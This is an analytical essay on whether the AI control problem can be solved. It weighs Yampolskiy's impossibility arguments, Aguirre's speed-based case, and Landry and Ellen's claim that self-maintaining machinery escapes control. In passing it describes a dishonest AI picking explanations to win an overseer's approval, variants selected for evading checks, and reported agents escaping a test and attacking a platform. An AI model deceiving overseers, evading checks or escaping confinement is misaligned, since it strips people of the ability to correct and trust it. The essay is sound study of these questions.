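# Whether the AI control problem can be solved, and what safety means for systems that change

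## What the control problem asks and what "unsolvable" can mean

The AI control problem is how people can remain safely in charge while using machines more capable than themselves. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the worry to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 of thinking machines that would outstrip "our feeble powers" and take control. Sustained research began only in the 2000s and 2010s, and researchers still disagree about whether the problem can be solved.

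The control problem now concerns existing AI systems as well as future ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI behaviour that undermines control is now a major obstacle to safety testing. It adds that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so the people nominally in charge may struggle to understand the oversight.

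### The terms

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem before offering his own. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he asks how humanity can remain "safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This definition requires humanity to be both in control and safe, but one is possible without the other. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of the problem, staying in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent, from a wide sense, making sure that AI turns out well by human standards. A machine that ran the world kindly but took no orders would solve the problem only in the wide sense.

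Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write at length about losing control seldom say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people might keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without being able to direct every machine involved. In *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*, Remmelt Ellen (2025, published as Remmelt) describes control more mechanically, as a feedback loop that detects an AI system's effects, models and simulates them, compares them with a reference and corrects them. This definition is much more demanding, since any effect outside the loop is out of control.

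Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Jha and colleagues find that the term covers three different ideals: reliable performance of tasks, avoidance of social harm, and avoidance of a takeover by machines with bad aims. Work towards one can set back another. Training a model to make fewer factual errors makes it more reliable, but also more competent, and therefore more dangerous if its aims are wrong. The dispute over solvability mostly concerns takeover. Alignment is one route to control, and restraint from outside is another. "AI control" also names a narrower research programme, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes as monitoring and intervention that still work when an untrusted system is trying to subvert them.

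Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. The threshold for AGI varies. OpenAI's charter sets it at outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Control Problem*, an essay setting out a position that Ellen shares with Forrest Landry, uses "AGI" differently, to mean only learning machinery that can maintain and replace its own parts without people. A fully automated economy would count, but a model in a data centre that depends on people for chips and electricity would not, however capable it was. A proof about one kind of system therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

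Last, a changing system is one whose weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), code, memory, hardware or goals change after someone has checked it, whether the system or a person makes the change. Yampolskiy's examples range in difficulty from a fixed tic-tac-toe program, whose source code a person can verify completely, to a superintelligence that repeatedly rewrites itself, using each gain in capability to make the next rewrite. He studies the hardest case, reasoning that whoever solves it can also handle the milder ones. That is right, but failing to solve the hardest case would not show that the milder ones are unsolvable.

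### Four claims in one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field, distinguishes two uses of "impossible" in his essay *On Doing the Impossible*, on the site Read the Sequences. One refers to a mathematical proof of impossibility from given axioms, and the other is a confession that "I can't see any way to do that." He admits that all his own past uses were confessions. The distinction is useful, but the argument over AI needs a slightly finer one, because "unsolvable" can refer to at least four different claims.

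The strongest sense of "unsolvable" is that a solution would contradict stated axioms. A proof of this is final if the axioms describe the world and the theorem is about what people actually wanted. In a 2006 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that such a proof would have to show, roughly, that no AI can modify itself over many rounds while keeping its goals knowably stable and its total chance of failure low. Yampolskiy surveyed the pessimists who wrote before him and found opinions but no proofs.

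A different claim is that no procedure can decide every case. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume we already have a "judge", a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. They use Turing's halting problem to show that no program can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. This result limits what we can check, but leaves open whether well-behaved systems exist.

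Other questions could be answered by a procedure if anyone had enough computing power. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, and if its input is *L* bits long, there are only 2^*L* possible inputs, so in principle the judge could check every one. Melo and colleagues call this question "decidable, though intractable". Even a black-and-white picture 28 pixels on a side has 784 bits, which makes about 10^236 possible pictures, far too many to check. But intractability is a weaker obstacle than contradiction, because it applies to a particular method and to the worst case. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* describes how better algorithms, machine learning and hardware have brought many problems of notorious worst-case difficulty within practical reach.

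Finally, "unsolvable" can mean that nobody will solve the problem in time. This is Yudkowsky's view. He has said that with 200 years to work and no penalty for failing, he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances. His 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster, as quoted in *The Control Problem*, concerns what researchers are on course to do "in practice in time on the first critical try", and he expressly says he is not claiming that a solution is impossible in principle. Unlike a theorem, a forecast like this could change with more money, more talent or slower AI development.

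### Three problems that looked alike

It can be very difficult to tell which of these claims is true of a hard problem before anyone settles it. Able people at first failed to solve powered flight, Hilbert's decision problem and the perfect distributed database, and the three problems had quite different outcomes.

The Wright brothers showed in December 1903 that powered flight was possible, which respectable scientists had doubted. One working aeroplane was enough to prove it, without a general theory of which machines can fly.

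David Hilbert's problem, by contrast, turned out to be unsolvable. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would take any statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, and determine in finitely many steps whether it is valid. Hilbert was an optimist ("We must know. We will know!"), but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing separately proved that no such procedure exists. Logicians have nevertheless developed methods that settle whole families of statements, and software that proves many individual ones.

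The database case is the most instructive because its proof is short. Engineers wanted a data store spread over several computers that would always be consistent (every reader sees the latest entry), always be available (every request gets an answer) and tolerate splits in the network. Suppose the network splits in two, a customer changes an entry on one side, and another customer asks for that entry on the other. The second computer has not received the change, so it must either return the old entry, which breaks consistency, or give no answer, which breaks availability. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no system could meet all three requirements, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. Distributed databases still run much of the internet, because their designers relax one of the requirements. Some databases return slightly stale data during a split, and others refuse some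 requests until the network reconnects.

So an impossibility theorem about AI control would leave us to ask which demand to relax, and whether anyone could live with the result. Nobody could correct a permanent loss of control to machines the way a bank corrects a stale balance the next morning. Yampolskiy holds that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". *The Control Problem* adds that we can't use the Wrights' method of testing an aeroplane by flying it, because nobody would get a second attempt if the test caused human extinction.

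### How much the quantifiers matter

Much of the disagreement depends on the words "every", "some" and "any". Write C(*M*, *A*) for "method *M* keeps AI system *A* safely under control", and let *A* range over systems above some high level of capability. Then:

- No single method controls every such system: ¬∃*M* ∀*A* C(*M*, *A*).
- Some method controls at least one such system: ∃*A* ∃*M* C(*M*, *A*).
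- No method controls any such system: ¬∃*A* ∃*M* C(*M*, *A*).

Even if no single method can control every AI, people might still be able to control some capable ones. The claim that no method can control any capable system is far stronger, and a single controllable one would refute it. Without the restriction to capable systems, the tic-tac-toe program would already refute it.

The result from Melo and colleagues rules out a universal checker, but they say plainly that it does not rule out building aligned systems. If a finite set of components is known to have the desired property, and they are combined only by operations that preserve it, every resulting system has the property too. They also describe a cruder construction, in which a computable function checks each output against what people want and any output it rejects is replaced with a harmless approved one. This works for any model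 that is sure to halt. The existence proof is sound, but it depends on a function that nobody knows how to write, which Melo and colleagues concede is the main practical difficulty.

A developer can choose which system to build and so doesn't need a method for controlling every possible one, but other people make their own choices. Yampolskiy quotes a "global version" of the control problem, which requires control over all advanced AI everywhere, and a short proof that it has no solution. In the proof, someone extracts the code of an AI program that has been proved safe, removes the safeguards and distributes the altered copy so widely that nobody can recall it. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a provably safe AI exists. It concerns policing what people do with software and doesn't support the claim that no capable AI is controllable.

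Whether control is possible also depends on how reliable it has to be. Yampolskiy's central argument is that nobody can have control and safety together "with 100% certainty", though he allows that safer AI is achievable. The notes to *Ep 233* of The Great Simplification, a podcast on which he appeared, drop the qualification about certainty and include the question of what would change if we knew that safe superintelligence was "a mathematical impossibility". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, took nearly the opposite attitude to imperfection. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, he said it was "not necessarily that damning" if no "perfectly scalable" method existed for turning an arbitrarily sophisticated AI into an aligned one, since people might still succeed almost all the time.

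### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy argues that the burden of proof falls on those who think the control problem can be solved. He says computer scientists normally show that a problem is not in an unsolvable class before they spend resources on it, and that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He seems to be right about the missing proof, but the norm he describes is more doubtful. The Wright brothers had no prior proof that flight was possible, and mathematicians routinely work on conjectures that may turn out to be false.

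Yudkowsky thinks that calling friendly AI impossible is the extravagant claim, because it generalises over "every possible mind design", including those nobody has thought of yet, and a single counterexample would refute it. His logic is hard to fault, and a claim this broad needs a proof. But a proof can cover infinitely many designs at once, as Church and Turing's did, so the claim's breadth is no reason to think it unprovable.

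Christiano said in 2019 that, in his experience, clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either provably impossible or solvable within a few years or decades, and that many that resist the first attempts are solved after ten years of work. Early failure on alignment is therefore weak evidence that it is unsolvable. By the same reasoning, this point weakens with time, because the longer a cleanly stated problem survives serious effort, the more likely it is that the clean version has no solution. Even then, he would expect a messier problem to remain, one that takes a great deal of work and is solved gradually.

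People can get short-tempered in this debate. In the comments on *The Control Problem*, one reader insists that the first AI could make its single action, probably the launch of another AI, "extremely robust". The reply is that whoever claims this bears the burden of proof. Ellen has also complained that researchers tend to assert in a sentence that the problem is solvable and support the claim with a loose analogy, such as that people manage to align with one another.

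Both camps have a point, because they are answering different questions. One is whether the control problem has a solution, which remains open because nobody has proved it either way. The other is whether a company may build a machine that could kill everyone. There it seems fair to ask the builder for evidence of safety, even if some safe design were known to exist in principle. People arguing about the second question often use the language of the first.

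There are five main positions. Yampolskiy argues that complete control of superintelligence is impossible in principle and that anything less is not good enough. Landry and Ellen argue that self-maintaining machinery would escape any control as its parts change, and would eventually make the world unlivable for people. They compare these limits on control to the limits on perpetual motion. Yudkowsky thinks a solution exists in principle but that humanity is not on course to find it in time. Christiano thinks ordinary research may well solve the problem, and that today's researchers need only leave their successors, human or artificial, in a reasonable position to continue. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that the only viable path to controllable AGI is to build systems that people can prove are safe.

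## The case that complete control is impossible in principle

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy argues that the control problem can't be solved. He thought the paper was the first devoted entirely to this question. He holds that researchers won't find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible". He goes through the types of control a person could have over a machine and tries to show that each one fails. He then lists theorems from other fields that, in his view, any solution would have to contradict.

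### The demand for certainty

Both arguments start from the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, just as cryptographers assume the cleverest possible attacker. Yampolskiy adds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face this case. He also asks for certainty, arguing that the public won't accept errors from a machine even if it makes fewer than a person would, and that any chance of a mistake is too much when it could end humanity.

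There is good reason to be strict here, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive equals about eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

But nothing people make meets a standard of certainty, so we learn nothing specific about AI from the fact that superintelligence fails it. Yampolskiy himself quotes the remark that "nothing human-made has ever been shown to be incapable of failing". If that is right, bridges and vaccines fail the standard too, and so does the tic-tac-toe program that he calls fully controllable, since the computer running it could develop a fault.

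Because extinction allows no second attempt, we have good reason to demand a very small chance of failure, but not a zero chance. Demanding zero would require treating extinction as infinitely bad. We then could not do anything that might cause it, and we also could not decline to build a machine that might prevent it, for example by stopping a pandemic. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) come close to this difficulty in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*. They accept that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", ask how much would be enough, and remark that the question resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite prize outweighs every finite consideration. The useful questions are therefore how small the chance of failure can be made and whether it would stay small over years of change.

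### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy illustrates his types of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under **explicit control** the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under **implicit control** it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under **aligned control** it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
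- Under **delegated control** it doesn't wait for an order. It has already stopped at the gym, because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

With each successive type on the list, the passenger decides less and the machine decides more. Yampolskiy claims that none of them provides both safety and control: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

Yampolskiy has two objections to explicit control. The practical one is that people give foolish and malicious orders, and a perfectly obedient machine would carry them out. Told to stop the car, for example, it would stop in the middle of a highway. The formal objection is a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Suppose someone orders the machine, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. Both cases are contradictory, so no machine can obey every order it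 might receive. Yampolskiy distinguishes this from an order like "draw a four-sided triangle", which is merely impossible to carry out.

The proof is valid but proves very little. A designer can program the car to report any self-contradictory order and carry on as before. The car then fails to obey one order, but the passenger loses nothing. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as the ability to influence a system to bring about the states of the world one wants. "Disobey!" doesn't specify any state of the world, so a car that ignores it is no less under control in this sense.

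Yampolskiy points out that "Disobey!" is one of a family of self-defeating orders, so a rule against this one alone would not be enough. Designers can block the whole family by restricting the language in which the machine takes orders. A car that accepts only destinations, speeds and "stop" cannot receive an order about its own obedience. Logicians can avoid the original paradox in much the same way, by using a language that cannot describe its own sentences as true. A machine that takes orders in ordinary English would have to judge which ones are self-defeating, and a defender of the proof could fairly say that this is no longer explicit control. It is implicit control, which is closer to what most people would want from a car.

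A more worrying order is "from now on, ignore everything I say". This is consistent, and a machine that obeyed it would be permanently out of control. But a designer can guard against this too, by making sure no order can cancel the stop command.

Brcic and Yampolskiy say that an earlier version of the proof holds "under degenerate conditions" and covers only explicit control, and that the other three types of control need more research. They also note that the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves.

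Yampolskiy has since more or less accepted the comparison with people. In an interview for The Great Simplification (2026), he said that we have never managed to make a safe human either, but that people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain an individual. He said this would not work against something "a million times smarter". This is a better argument than the "Disobey!" paradox, but a different one, because it depends entirely on the gap in power.

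Delegated control gives people no control by definition, and Yampolskiy thinks it would also be unsafe. He criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together. Yampolskiy objects that the AI would serve these improved people, whose wishes might horrify present ones. It would then have to force those wishes on us or alter us until we shared them, and in the second case, he says, "modern people would cease to exist". The improved people might even decide that it is wrong to have children and let humanity die out.

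He supports this partly by arguing that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values "would not be very useful". That doesn't follow, since a doctor who shares her patient's wish that the patient live is still useful because she knows more medicine. The worry about improved wishes is harder to dismiss, since learning more does change what people want, and nobody knows how much of our present values would survive ten million steps of learning. But Yudkowsky's proposal also lets the improved people say how their wishes should be interpreted, and they might well wish for us to be left to change at our own pace.

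Yampolskiy compares people under the good version of delegated control to a baby with devoted parents, well looked after but not in charge. This arrangement would solve the control problem only in the wide sense. How bad it would be depends on how much people value being in charge for its own sake, which can't be determined by mathematical proof.

That leaves implicit and aligned control, which are closest to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Yampolskiy gives them only one paragraph, in which he describes them as compromises between the two extremes. He argues that as a system becomes more capable, its autonomy grows and our control shrinks, and that "increased autonomy is synonymous with decreased safety". His own example contradicts this, because the car that waits for the shoulder has more autonomy than the one that stops in traffic, and it is safer. He also allows that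 people could find a balance at which a system was very beneficial and carried "only a limited degree of risk".

When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, one reader objected that it handled the two extremes poorly and didn't support its claim that nothing in between could work. The objection seems right. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also give a formal reason to doubt that protection and respect exclude each other. They define a property called shutdown instructability, a version of the idea that a system should follow an overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. They prove that a system with this property would shut down when appropriate, preserve people's autonomy and avoid harming the user. Protection and respect are therefore compatible in theory, though the proof doesn't show that anyone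 can build a superintelligence with this property.

Yampolskiy considers malicious use the hardest point for his opponents. He argues that if an AI resists control by bad people, the rest of us can't use it as we see fit either, and if it doesn't resist, we may lose much more than control. We might avoid both outcomes with the kinds of controls used in cars. A key limits who can give orders, and a speed limiter blocks one kind of order from everyone but allows the rest. Neither device is perfect, and a stolen key to a superintelligence would be a catastrophe, but this is again a question of how much reliability is enough.

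### Theorems from other fields

In feedback posted under von Wendt and Ellen's summary of Yampolskiy's paper, Linda Linsefors complained that the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold the most important, its survey of impossibility results. The survey relies on the principle that if solving problem A requires solving problem B, and B has no solution, then A has none either. Yampolskiy finds candidates for B in control theory, philosophy, economics, physics and the search for extraterrestrial life. He concludes that solving the control problem would imply that several established results are wrong.

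Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty results, some proven and some conjectured, and sort them by what makes the task impossible. The table gives an example of each kind and a common way around it.

| What blocks a solution | Example | A usual way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction: finite proofs cannot settle every case | Rice's theorem: no procedure can test all programs for a non-trivial feature of their behaviour | Check one program designed to be easy to check |
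| Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same observations | Behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences | Add assumptions about how people behave |
| Induction: many theories fit the same finite data | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well | Use the structure that real problems have |
| Trade-offs: nothing can score highest on every measure | Arrow's theorem: no voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions | Give up one of the conditions |
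| Intractability: the answer takes too much computation | Working out an action's ethics from all its possible consequences | Approximate, or look less far ahead |

The argument from B to A works only if control requires B in its most general form, which it usually doesn't. One example is the fairness theorem that Yampolskiy cites. Suppose a bank's program predicts who will default on a loan. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. The program catches 80% of the defaulters in each group and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, so its error rates are the same for both groups. In the first group it flags 40 defaulters and 10 other people, so 80% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 16 defaulters and 16 other people, so only half are right. Unless the program is perfect or the two groups default at the same rate, no adjustment can make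 the share of defaulters caught, the share of other people wrongly flagged, and the share of flags that are right all equal across the groups.

That is a real limit, and a human loan officer faces it too. But people can still control the program. The bank or the law has to choose which measure matters most, and can then require the program to meet it.

A similar result shows that a machine can't work out people's preferences from their behaviour alone. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and we can't tell which from the moves. The machine can do much better if it also assumes that most players want to win, but somebody has to supply that assumption, and it may be wrong.

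Yampolskiy cites a proof from physics, by David Wolpert, that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. The proof does not rule out human control of an AI, which only requires control in one direction.

Yampolskiy's theorem on unpredictability holds that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But we can often predict what matters without predicting each decision. A weak chess player who can't foresee a strong program's moves can still safely predict that it will win and that all its moves will be legal. Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that the proof leaves room for imperfect predictions that are still precise enough, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

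Yampolskiy answers the complaint about generality in one case, Rice's theorem. He agrees that developers can in theory avoid the theorem's limits by designing a program with safety in mind. In practice, he says, a leading machine learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so there is only about a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers build the first AGI. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance is about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary machine. Attendance is a rough guide to who will build what, and a carelessly built program is still one particular program, which may or may not be possible to check. Yampolskiy is also now predicting that people less concerned with safety will build AGI first, which doesn't show that control is impossible in principle.

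One of the survey's new results, which bears more directly on control, concerns a machine that must explain each decision to a person who can veto it. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that, without a complete record of the computation, many different explanations will fit the same decision, and a dishonest machine can offer whichever one is most likely to win approval. The better its model of the person, the more easily it can deceive them. This is a serious problem for human oversight, but designers can make such deception harder by having a separate system produce the explanation, because the machine then has to predict what that system will say as well as how the person will respond.

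Yampolskiy falls back on the claim that even if researchers deal with some of these obstacles, many others will remain. But a long list of theorems adds little if each is about a more general task than the one people face. Brcic and Yampolskiy draw a more modest conclusion, which is much easier to defend. They conclude that the deductive results rule out perfect guarantees, but that the limits are "a lot less strict" once we allow for uncertainty.

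### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, also thinks people could not control superintelligence, but his argument depends less on logic than on how fast such a system would act. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

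He then asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time fifty times more slowly than her rapidly growing company. If she takes a day to consider a proposal, seven weeks pass at the company before she answers, and the proposal may no longer exist. She can read only a tiny fraction of what her staff write, so she has to rely on summaries, and the staff decide what goes into them.

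Aguirre argues that control over a superintelligence would be adversarial and that people would lose. He also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could not be meaningfully controlled, because the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control "either impossible or meaningless". For example, a loyal employee who receives an order that is seven weeks out of date has to choose between following it and doing what the chief executive would have wanted. Yampolskiy calls the first explicit control and the second aligned control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that Aguirre's paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

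The analogy is persuasive about day-to-day management, but some kinds of control need very little bandwidth. Shareholders who meet once a year can still dismiss a board. A circuit breaker cuts the power faster than any electrician could react, because somebody decided in advance what should trip it. Neither method copes well with dangers that nobody foresaw, and a superintelligence would presumably produce plenty of those. The other remedy is to make the company stop at each important step and wait for the chief executive. Nothing in logic or physics prevents this, but a rival company that doesn't wait will overtake it. Aguirre's third argument concerns this kind of pressure, which comes from competitive races and the economic rewards of delegating more to machines.

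The case from speed is therefore strongest as a claim about what people will do on their present course. Aguirre says a path to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist" through formally verified systems that developers expand gradually and with extreme care, but it would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. On the present path, he expects the first developer of superintelligence to lose control of it quickly, if they ever had it. *Control Inversion* does not recommend any policy, but a few months earlier, in March, Aguirre (2025) had argued in *Keep the Future Human* for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence altogether.

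### From safer AI to a permanent ban

Yampolskiy's practical advice has become much harder since 2022. The journal paper ended by calling for more safety research, arguing that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". It also suggested that governments consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. By 2025 he was reaching a much larger audience, and his interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO drew millions of views. Holistic News' *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity* describes the interview under the heading "Safe AI Does Not Exist".

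On 1 September 2026 he told The Great Simplification that a pause would not be enough and that general superintelligence must be permanently banned. He is happy for companies to build narrow systems, such as a model that only folds proteins. He said the developers of superintelligence are attempting to build a "perpetual safety machine", which would never make a mistake no matter how much it improved itself, who attacked it or what new data it met. He also said his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from confinement was confirmed by a recent break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in shows that the confinement in that test was inadequate, but not that every possible confinement would be.

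The comparison with perpetual motion supports his argument less than it seems to. Conservation of energy is among the best-tested laws in science, while "complex software always slips up eventually" is a generalisation from experience, although a good one. Also, engineers who accept that they can't build a perpetual motion machine still build very efficient engines.

Yampolskiy is often quoted as putting the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 99% or more. He told The Great Simplification that the number just expresses the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, in the way that anyone would put the odds of a perpetual motion machine at zero. The estimate assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence and that losing control of it leads to our being killed. He addressed the second assumption by saying that it would be "a question of time before it decides to do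 something with us". In 2022 he had been more careful, writing that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk".

A permanent ban also has to last forever, in every country, despite changes of government and steadily cheaper computing. Nobody can guarantee that. Yampolskiy could reasonably answer that a ban that probably works is far better than none, but then he is weighing probabilities, and people who want to build a superintelligence that is probably controllable can ask him to judge their proposal the same way.

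## The case that control fails as a system's parts are replaced

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, agree with Yampolskiy that nobody should build AGI. Their argument is mostly about maintenance, and it doesn't require a machine that outwits people or even one with bad aims. Every part of a machine eventually fails and has to be replaced. Landry and Ellen argue that, over many rounds of replacement, self-maintaining machinery would come to create the conditions it needs, and that people couldn't live in those conditions. If they are right, even an AI that started out devoted to human welfare would eventually kill everyone.

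### Control, AGI and safety in Ellen's terms

The control loop in *The Control Problem* has five steps: detect, model, simulate, compare and correct. Suppose an automated chip factory leaks a solvent into a river. A sensor has to detect the solvent. The control system then has to model the river, simulate where the solvent will go, compare the result with a limit that keeps people safe, and correct the leak by closing a valve. If the system has no sensor for this solvent, none of the later steps happens.

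Every step in the control loop misses something. Sensors are noisy, models leave things out, simulations of chaotic processes soon become inaccurate, and corrections arrive late. Ellen argues that these gaps compound. For example, if each step works for 99% of effects and the failures are independent, the loop works for only about 95%. He thinks this also limits alignment, because even a well-meaning AI would need such a loop to keep its effects in line with its values.

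He also accepts that every method of control is incomplete, so the question is whether the control that is possible would be enough. Chin and colleagues also describe control as a loop, and add that the loop needs enough capacity to handle the range of disturbances it faces.

Landry and Ellen define AGI as self-maintaining "machinery" rather than a "machine" because they picture a population of parts that the system can swap, copy and connect in new ways, not a single being with a fixed body. This matters because good intentions at the top of such a system might not govern what happens among its parts.

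The argument uses a very low standard of safety. *Limits to Control*, a reference page that Ellen last edited in July 2025, defines AI as safe if the surrounding conditions it causes stay within the range that people need to survive. Machines that ruled over us and ignored our wishes would meet this standard as long as we could eat and breathe. Other authors set much stricter standards, but a low one suits an impossibility argument because machinery that fails it would fail the stricter ones too.

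### An unbounded risk and a certain one

Ellen makes a weaker claim and a stronger one. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that AGI has caused human extinction within *t* years of its introduction.

- **Uncontainability**: nobody can soundly guarantee that *F*(*t*) stays below any reasonable limit over the long term.
- **Convergence**: *F*(*t*) approaches 1 as *t* grows.

Uncontainability is a claim about what people can establish, so it could be true even if AGI were safe, just as a bridge that no engineer can inspect may be sound. Ellen thinks it is reason enough never to build AGI, just as most people would refuse to drive across that bridge. Convergence is a claim about what would happen, so it needs much more support.

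Convergence is also less alarming than it sounds without a stated rate. If the risk were one in a billion every year forever, *F*(*t*) would approach 1 but take about 700 million years to reach a half. Ellen writes that "long term" means infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice, but a proof about infinite time wouldn't establish anything about the next few centuries.

### From worn parts to an unlivable planet

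Landry and Ellen call the process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material a system is made of, such as silicon and metal for machines or carbon compounds and water for people.

Chips burn out and motors wear down, so the argument holds that machinery running without people must make its own spare parts, which means operating mines, chemical plants and chip factories. The replacements won't all match the originals. Some will run code that the system has learned since, some will come off the production line slightly different, and some will connect to other parts in new ways.

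A few of these differences will happen to make a part last longer, or lead the system to produce more parts like it, and those differences will become more common. Imagine that one factory's control software happens to keep the surrounding air a little drier. The factory's machines rust less, so it outperforms the others, and the system copies its software to them. Nothing in the system planned to dry out the air. For this reason, Ellen prefers the word "needs" to "incentives". He points out that small dinosaurs with hair-like growths on their front legs had no incentive to develop feathers, even though their descendants fly. The better-known idea of instrumental convergence, by contrast, is about deliberate planning, in which an AI gathers resources because they are useful for nearly any goal.

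A careful AI would look for harmful variants and remove them, but it can remove only the ones it detects. Variants whose side effects no sensor detects survive and multiply, so the checks select for variants that evade them, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Better checks would catch more variants, but the ones they missed would be even harder to detect.

Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite infects the cat. The rat loses even though it is far more capable than the parasite. Ellen admits that the comparison is flawed, but in a way that makes things worse for us. *Toxoplasma* kills its host, so there is some selection for rats that resist it, whereas a variant that harms only people might not harm the machinery at all. In evolutionary terms, Ellen says,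 people would be the parasites, because we would be holding back the machinery's growth for our own benefit. Any safety system we built in would resemble a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and selection would remove it.

The last step in the argument is that machines and people need different surroundings. Ellen gives the example of computer chips. Manufacturers have to heat silicon above 1,400 °C to melt it (he writes "silicon dioxide", but the figure fits silicon), while finished chips run best when very cold. People couldn't survive at either temperature.

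Melting silicon is a weak example, because chip-makers already do it near their staff, and keeping the heat inside the furnace is cheaper than letting it escape. Ellen concedes that temperature and pressure are easy to measure and control, and says the danger lies in innumerable subtler conditions. Oxygen and water vapour would have been better examples, since both corrode metal and we can't live without them. Even then, different needs don't have to conflict: fish and cattle need very different surroundings, and neither has driven out the other. The conclusion follows only if the machinery keeps growing until it has altered every place where people can live.

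Landry estimates that selection among the parts of such machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem. Life on Earth took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could start a mass extinction. Ellen gives several reasons why machinery would be quicker. It would start with functions that people had already built, copy code quickly and exactly, and reproduce hardware in days to months. It would also need conditions very unlike the Earth's present ones, so it would have more to change. These are good reasons to expect machinery to evolve faster than animals do, but Ellen offers no calculation that yields 500 years, so the figure is best treated as Landry's personal judgment.

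### Whether enough control is possible

Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped edit, gives the clearest statement of the argument. Petillo breaks it into nine steps. Ellen and others agreed in the comments that the crux is the fifth, the premise that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system could have.

Petillo explains why someone might believe this premise, though he doesn't try to prove it. The atoms in a box of gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so we can predict the pressure well. But when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. If an AI's effects on the world are more like the three orbiting bodies, the AI couldn't predict those effects, however intelligent it was.

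However, controlling something doesn't always require a long forecast. Errors that grow exponentially are manageable if someone notices and corrects them quickly enough. The pulls of the Sun and the Earth leave the James Webb Space Telescope in an unstable balance, so small errors in its course grow. Its operators correct them with a short engine burn every few weeks.

Landry could reply that the telescope's operators know exactly what to measure. When one reader of Petillo's summary objected that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates, Landry brought up Boeing. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the company and its regulator had strong reason to tighten their procedures, but a panel still came off another 737 MAX in flight. Control fails, he said, where "intelligence forgot to look". In most branches of engineering, people overlook fewer factors as they learn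 more. He argues that this wouldn't happen with an AI that keeps learning, because it would keep acquiring new ways to behave.

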